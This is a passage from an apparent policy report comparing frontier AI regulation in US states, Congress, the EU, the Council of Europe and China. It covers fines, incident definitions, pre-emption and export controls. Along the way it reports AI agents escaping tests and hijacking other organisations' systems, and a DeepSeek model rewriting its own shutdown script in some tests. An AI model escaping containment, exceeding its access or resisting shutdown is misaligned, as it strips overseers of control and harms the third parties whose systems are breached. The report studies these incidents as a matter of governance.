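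The details on New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those on the Illinois audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual audits. California does not yet require them, so it depends on what developers report and what their employees reveal.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

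The California law falls between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule. The state can fine a large developer for failing to follow the framework it wrote for itself. But the developer may change that framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company under pressure from a rival could therefore lower its standards legally. It would have to disclose the change, which a voluntary pledge does not require, but the state could not hold it to the old standard.

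### Small fines and missing powers

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York legislature had voted for $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the figures down.

The smallest developer subject to the full set of duties, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024, or $1 million about every minute and a half. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of its valuation. SB 1047's penalties would at least have increased with the cost of the compute used for training.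 A run that used $1 billion of compute would have exposed its developer to a fine of up to $100 million.

A small fine may still be enough to enforce a duty that costs little to meet. Publishing a safety framework costs a large company very little, so it has little to gain by refusing. Most of the leading developers were publishing frameworks before any law required them to. But a company about to sell shares or launch a product might well pay $1 million to keep an embarrassing incident quiet for a few months. And if a state ever required developers to delay a release, a fine of this size would hardly matter, since even a company at the revenue threshold takes in about $42 million a month.

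The definition of an incident also leaves a large gap. In May 2026 OpenAI agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, writes that the public learned of this only in September, although OpenAI officials had known for weeks. California's 15-day rule was already in force. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, with an exception for models that deceive their developers to escape controls. Agents that hijack a website without hurting anyone might meet neither condition, in which case the developer would not have to tell the state about the kind of warning sign that regulators most need.

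None of the three laws caps a model's capability or training compute, requires a licence, or lets an official block a release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state, but implementation cannot add powers that the law does not grant. Some states are turning to the courts instead. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order would restrict OpenAI far more than any of the three laws does.

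### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law or policy overrides state law on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate rules restrict non-budget measures in such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Several Republican governors had joined Democrats in opposing it.

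Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and failed again. On 11 December 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. The order also threatened the broadband funding of states that had such laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. California's law took effect three weeks after the order, and New York has since begun registering developers.

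In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have created federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for suspending state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could override all three state frontier laws. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft's federal safety framework the best yet proposed, but judges the draft "net-negative" overall because it would displace so much state law. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected,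 calling pre-emption a "non-starter".

Obernolte and Trahan soon narrowed it. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, took over the parts of the draft that dealt with frontier developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. The two other serious bills on frontier AI also leave stronger state laws in place, a change that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls "remarkable". In about a year and a half, the main proposal in Congress had changed from a ten-year moratorium on state rules to federal rules that states could strengthen.

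### Would state rules hand China the lead?

CSIS attributes federal opposition to the state laws to worries that overregulation will affect AI development. This argument is a serious one for people who see AI development as a race. Developers sell in every state, so the strictest state can set the rule for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere had no say in it and no state is responsible for national security. Each additional law also brings its own deadlines and definitions. Chinese developers that release open-weight models from abroad avoid most of these requirements, as they do the federal review, so on this view the state laws slow only the American side.

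The counterargument is that these laws barely slow developers. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, and American developers released one stronger model after another. The pressure that held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June came from the federal government, not a state. The three state laws also aren't much of a patchwork so far, because New York and Illinois largely followed California's design, so a company can reuse most of the safety framework it wrote for one state in the others.

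This reply depends on the rules staying light. If a state could halt a training run or delay a release for six months, developers would face a serious burden that Chinese companies did not, and the argument about the race would be much stronger. In November California officials unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Unlike SB 53, these proposals could plausibly cause a developer to lose its lead.

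But the burden of fifty different laws is a reason to have one national standard, and the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state rules without setting one. A federal statute could give companies the uniformity they ask for and still bind them, so concern about a patchwork of state laws does not determine how strict a federal law should be.

### Four federal proposals

The bills now before Congress differ mainly in what a developer would have to do before releasing or using a new model.

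Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Like the Schiff and SAFE AI proposals, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. But it would not set binding federal safety standards, and private verification organisations would do the checking. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July version already allowed emergency orders to suspend a model, even one used only inside a company. Its definition of an incident was also wider than California's. It included loss of control even if nobody was hurt (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), so it would probably have covered the German website. The November revision adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

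Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it, although private verifiers would again carry out the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The legal difference would be large, because the June 2026 executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence, whereas a refusal under the bill would rest on a statute that companies could read and challenge.

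The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest in regulating development itself. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would revive and extend the kind of responsibility California gave up after SB 1047. The bill would also let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

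That would be a legal power to impose pacing. It is the part of the bill most open to the objection about China, since it would restrain American companies whatever Chinese ones did. But it might also make an agreement with China easier. The US government currently has no clear statutory power to limit training by American developers, so Beijing has reason to doubt any American promise to do so. An agency that could tighten or loosen the limit could match what China did.

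A compulsory check before release would depend on CAISI's staff and tools because, as Khan observes, it binds companies only as far as the agency can keep up with their releases. Khan suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies to cover, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This favours SAFE's evaluators over the private verifiers in the other two bills, provided that Congress pays for enough evaluators.

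The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine's main objection is that these traits describe models people already use. A vague ban would be hard to enforce fairly, but the bill would at least settle in advance what no company may build. The other three leave that decision to officials who will face pressure from industry.

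Companies are lobbying over the details. In June Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In October a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suggested it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A company's public support for binding rules is therefore a poor guide to which specific rules it will accept.

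### After the midterm elections

The outgoing Congress did little on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed compulsory government testing in 2025, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Congress had no consensus while the president still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

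*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Friendlier committee chairs will help these bills get hearings and votes. But most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Passing a federal law therefore requires Republican votes or the president's agreement. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act.

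In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light regulation. That forecast is reasonable for a bill like MONITOR, but the administration's position has been moving. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", but later that month he signed a safety accord with AI executives. In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year or more before Illinois will require audits. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". A narrow law on audits and emergency powers seems possible in 2027. Unless a serious accident changes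 his mind, Trump seems unlikely to accept a law that lets officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

Even if Congress passed SAFE quickly, the law might come too late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most of the other provisions would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and Trump signed it, the evaluators and the limits on growth would arrive around September 2028. Some developers expect AI to take over most of their research before then. If they are right, that transition would happen under the rules of three states, where the heaviest published fine is $3 million.

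## European law: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion could face a fine of $10.5 billion, far more than any of the American state laws allows. None of the leading frontier developers is European, so the EU gives up less by restraining them than the United States or China would. The EU also has less control over them, because they do most of their work elsewhere and need Europe mainly as a market.

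### Duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One part regulates AI by its use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Another regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by their capabilities.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a guide to which models are general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary (European Commission, *Article 51*). These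 provisions partly address the objection that compute will become outdated as a measure.

According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*, all developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents (Fortune, 2026). The Act therefore covers more dangers than the American federal framework does.

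None of these duties caps what a model can do, and developers don't need a licence to release one. But the duty to reduce risk comes from the statute, so a developer cannot lower the standard by rewriting its own safety framework, as it can in California. A Code of Practice sets out in more detail how to comply. Developers that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They judge this themselves, so the promise means little unless officials can challenge their judgement. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, had 140 staff, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office.

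The Act's incident rules have a gap similar to California's. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by actual harm: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property or the environment. The definition also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which might include a theft of personal data. The hijacking of the German website could still fall outside it.

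### Eleven days of revenue

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict them from the EU market (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*). A further regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how developers must give evaluators access and how the Commission must conduct a case that may end in a fine.

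According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies above a turnover of €500 million and equals about eleven days of revenue. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million.

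A fine of eleven days' revenue would hurt any company, but a developer might still decide to pay it if it expected a large reward for reaching the market two months before its rivals. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently and give it a hearing. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a contested case could take years.

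Losing access to the EU market could be a heavier penalty. If the €20 billion company earned a quarter of its revenue there (an invented share), 44 days without those sales would cost it as much as the maximum fine, and the losses would continue until it complied.

The Commission can also fine a company simply for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. This matters for verification because a developer that is breaking the rules cannot escape the risk of a fine by keeping inspectors out.

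### What the omnibus delayed

Competition had weakened European support for the Act well before these powers took effect. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Emmanuel Macron called for "innovation and acceleration", and US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By July, 44 European chief executives had asked for a delay in implementing the Act (Fuelle and Lang, 2025, *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*). The competitiveness argument is that European companies already trail American and Chinese ones, and costly rules on using AI would leave them further behind and more dependent on foreign technology.

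The Commission responded in 2025 with a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first large group of high-risk duties was due to apply. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the changes, the most important of which are these:

| | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
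| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

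The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which made compliance harder than expected. That is a good reason, since companies can hardly follow unfinished standards, but it doesn't explain every change. The omnibus also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, which they must now only "take measures to support". The stated aim of that change was to reduce the burden on businesses, particularly small ones.

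Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right, companies will probably ask for another delay as December 2027 approaches.

The omnibus made few changes to the duties that bear most directly on the AI race. The high-risk rules affect many European companies that build or use AI, while the systemic-risk rules fall on a few developers, most of them foreign. As with the American chip controls, much of the cost falls abroad, which makes the systemic-risk rules easier to keep in place.

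### Pressure from Washington

The United States can shift some of that cost back to Europe. Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a separate law on digital markets, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar threat. There is little sign so far that the tariff threat weakened the AI Act. Parliament had approved the omnibus before the Google fine, and the Commission's new powers started on schedule. The pressure could still lead the Commission to impose smaller fines, but that influence would be hard to see from outside.

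American export controls may cause a more direct conflict. The Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. That same month, the US restricted foreign use of Mythos. If a similar order were in force when the Commission demanded an evaluation, the developer might have to break American law to comply with European law.

### The first investigations

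The first real test of the new powers concerns AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. On 31 July, two days before the powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission made its first formal requests for information in early September, without naming the recipients.

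The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question is whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October the expert panel held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission.

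In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A formal case will therefore have taken at least four months to open after the Commission's powers began, far longer than the American action against Anthropic in June. But the European procedure gives companies written criteria, a hearing and an appeal, which is close to what Anthropic asked Washington for.

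The Act may not cover the incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the law exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction.

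Pistillo (2025) reads both exemptions narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, which was written for the testing organisation Apollo Research before the incidents. On this reading, the exemption for science applies only if science is the model's sole purpose, which excludes research aimed at better products. Pistillo compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would count as science, but work to improve the next commercial model would not.

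On this reading, the exemption for testing ends once a company starts using the model, even if only its own staff have access. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". A model that helps engineers in a Paris office write code would therefore be in service. Pistillo acknowledges that the question is open. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, supports the opposite reading for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights.

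The Commission may have a better argument under the duty to manage systemic risk, which applies throughout the life of any model the Act covers, including development before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be strongest if the escaped model, or a later version of it, went on sale in Europe. If the model never left the laboratory except by accident, the exemption for testing would be much harder to overcome. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent on someone else's servers is operating in the real world, but the phrase probably refers to planned trials.

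The answer matters beyond these two companies because developers can use their strongest models to automate AI research long before they sell them, if they sell them at all. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate this research as a source of systemic risk. If the exemption is broad, the Commission might have no say at the stage when recursive self-improvement would begin. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act would not cover a model that an American company uses only in California, unless staff in Europe use its output.

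### What a large market can demand

The Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trains the model, and compute used outside the EU counts toward the threshold. A developer can escape these duties only by keeping the model off the EU market. Meta did so in July 2024, when it withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

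How much the EU can demand therefore depends on what its market is worth to developers. A developer that earns a quarter of its revenue there would comply if doing so cost 5 per cent of its total revenue, but would leave if it cost 40 per cent. Documentation and testing probably cost much less than the market is worth, but a year's pause in training larger models might cost more, especially for a company that expected a rival to overtake it in that time. Withdrawal would also leave Europeans exposed, because an AI system that escaped human control elsewhere could still harm them.

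OpenAI and Google have said they are cooperating with the Act, but such statements are easy to make. Anthropic's decision to share Mythos is slightly better evidence. It came two months before the Commission could have compelled access, so the approaching deadline may have influenced it. But Anthropic had also offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it may have wanted the goodwill.

A third party with a large market could in principle supply the penalty for racing that the prisoner's dilemma lacks, but a penalty based on market access affects the two sides unequally. American developers have large European sales to lose, while a Chinese developer that gives its model away may have few. Suppose that, in this report's first game, European rules impose an expected penalty of 3 on the American side and none on the Chinese side. The Chinese side still races, whatever the American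 side does. The American side then gets 1 from racing (4 − 3) and 0 from restraint, so it races too, despite the penalty.

The AI Act itself does not favour Chinese developers, because its systemic-risk threshold applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones. But enforcing the rules against a Chinese model that anyone can download would be as hard for the European Commission as for the US government.

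### A treaty that leaves the race alone

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a treaty with a wider reach. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Israel and the United States, then under Joe Biden. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in the first half of 2025.

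Countries that sign the convention are bound by it only if they also ratify it. It enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had ratified it by mid-2025. The Trump administration opposes global AI regulation and has little reason to seek ratification.

Countries that ratify the Council of Europe convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks to these, give people harmed by AI systems a way to complain and obtain a remedy, and protect privacy and equality. They must also consider whether some uses of AI require a moratorium or a ban, but each country decides whether to impose one.

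These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each government may apply the convention's rules directly or address the risks by other suitable means. That compromise followed pressure from the United States and others to limit the treaty to the public sector. It gives governments considerable freedom in how they regulate the companies that build frontier models.

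The convention also leaves out most of what drives competition between states. It excludes national defence altogether. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. Research and development on systems not yet in use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

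The Council of Europe convention sets no limit on compute or capabilities, so a government could obey it in full and still build larger models as fast as it liked. Rivals would have no breach to detect or punish. Parties report to a conference of members and set up their own national oversight, but the convention creates no court, inspectors or fines. China did not take part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and its joining would not require either China or the United States to slow down.

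## China's domestic AI rules and its proposals for global ones

Chinese law already restrains the country's AI companies, although sceptics of binding rules often argue that such rules would restrain only Western companies because China will not restrain its own. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed a government security assessment before they can offer most chatbots to the public, which US federal law has never required. But most Chinese duties concern the content that AI systems give people, and very few concern what frontier models can do, so the sceptics have a better case on the dangers that a treaty would address.

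### What Chinese law requires

The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out content that threatens state power or national unity, train on lawfully obtained data and protect personal information. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Hundreds of services have done so. The measures are binding because officials can order a provider to correct a breach or suspend its service.

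A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks that the assessment should look for: eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, and various commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights and failures of reliability. The list does not include loss of control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes Chinese regulation of domestically hosted AI as unusually well developed, especially for political censorship and monitoring.

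Later rules follow a similar pattern. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but it sets no limits for developers of frontier models. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, which is close to the fines under American state laws.

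| | Main duty or aim | Main concern | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Security assessment and registration before public launch | Political content, data, personal rights | Yes |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI output | Deception and tracing of content | Yes |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | State support for AI, with stronger risk monitoring | Network security and development | The AI article mainly directs the state |
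| AI companion rules, 2026 | Protection of minors, warnings about dependence | Emotional harm | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks | Technical guidance for each stage of development and use | Includes dangerous capabilities and loss of control | No |

China's companion rules require a security assessment when a service launches, when its technology changes substantially, and when it passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to a legal blog at the University of Cologne. The American and European rules for frontier models instead start from the compute used in training. Audience size is a sensible trigger if the worry is mass influence, but it would miss a very capable model that only a company's own engineers use. The 2023 measures have the same gap because they exclude research and internal use that involves no service to the public.

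Chinese officials discuss the more extreme dangers of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in version 2.0 of the official framework, including ways to roll a model back to an earlier version. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. But the frameworks are guidance, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

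China has no general AI law that could turn this guidance into duties. Several groups of legal scholars have written model laws, and one of these gained provisions on whistleblowers in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The third group to write one, at Nanjing University, has done so since then, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These drafts help shape the debate, but none is a government bill.

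China's existing rules delay launches and cost companies money, which is evidence against the claim that Beijing never burdens its companies during a race. However, the delay mostly affects the domestic market, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products, so complying does not put a Chinese company behind its American rivals there. China's content rules, like the American chip controls, are compatible with racing, and they are little evidence of whether China would accept a limit on frontier AI development.

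### Acceleration from behind

The government is also pushing hard to develop AI. Its 2017 plan set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

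Chips are the weak point of China's AI industry. Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41 per cent of domestic shipments in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on several of them, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin calls the shortage of compute "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Part of the burden on companies is the time their engineers must spend adapting models to domestic hardware.

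China is racing to catch up with the United States in AI but remains far behind. A UN scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's, according to Stanford figures cited by Fudan University, though this leaves out Chinese state spending. Being behind affects both how China develops AI and which global rules would suit it.

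### Why open weights are hard to limit

Giving models away is one way to compete from behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the world's largest open model by number of parameters. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the release in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

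Training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Webster suggests several reasons for giving such a model away. An open release attracts investors and talent, and a company short of chips can let users run the model on their own machines. Cheap Chinese models also undercut American companies' prices. Companies can also be divided internally. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that technicians at Moonshot said their researchers favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the income from closed models.

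Binding limits are hard to enforce on open-weight models because enforcement usually depends on controlling access after release. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in June, but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A regulator can still fine the developer, but the model stays in circulation, so any check has to come before release, and a mistake at that stage is permanent.

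Users can also remove protections. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek can apply those guardrails when it serves the model itself, but someone who downloads the weights may get the higher rate.

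Published models are the greatest difficulty for an international agreement because other developers can build on them. If the United States and China capped new training runs, a company in a third country could improve the best published model with far less compute than the cap allowed. The cap would still slow the creation of entirely new frontier models, but each model released before it took effect would give everyone outside the agreement a better starting point.

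Openness has some safety advantages. DeepSeek argues that it lets outsiders examine how models behave. It also reduces what a country can gain by leading, which makes restraint easier to sustain in the games described earlier. Webster points out that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware. Governments could therefore still ask data centres to watch for dangerous uses, although this would do little about smaller models or states with their own chips.

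### Signs of restriction

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also describes a May roundtable at which Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers of controls. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive models, or could offer them only within China.

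On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Models with more than 2 trillion parameters would also be restricted, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), so a new model the size of Kimi K3 would need an export licence.

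For open-source releases, however, the draft makes that licence automatic. The ministry says companies will in most cases be able to export as soon as they report. Models that are already public are exempt, as is access over the internet to a model that stays in China. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission to publish models and operate abroad (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

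Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so. That seems right, because once companies have to report each release, officials could replace automatic licences with real reviews without building a new system. But the draft regulates transfers out of China, not the training of a dangerous model or its use at home, which a government worried mainly about losing control of AI would also have to regulate.

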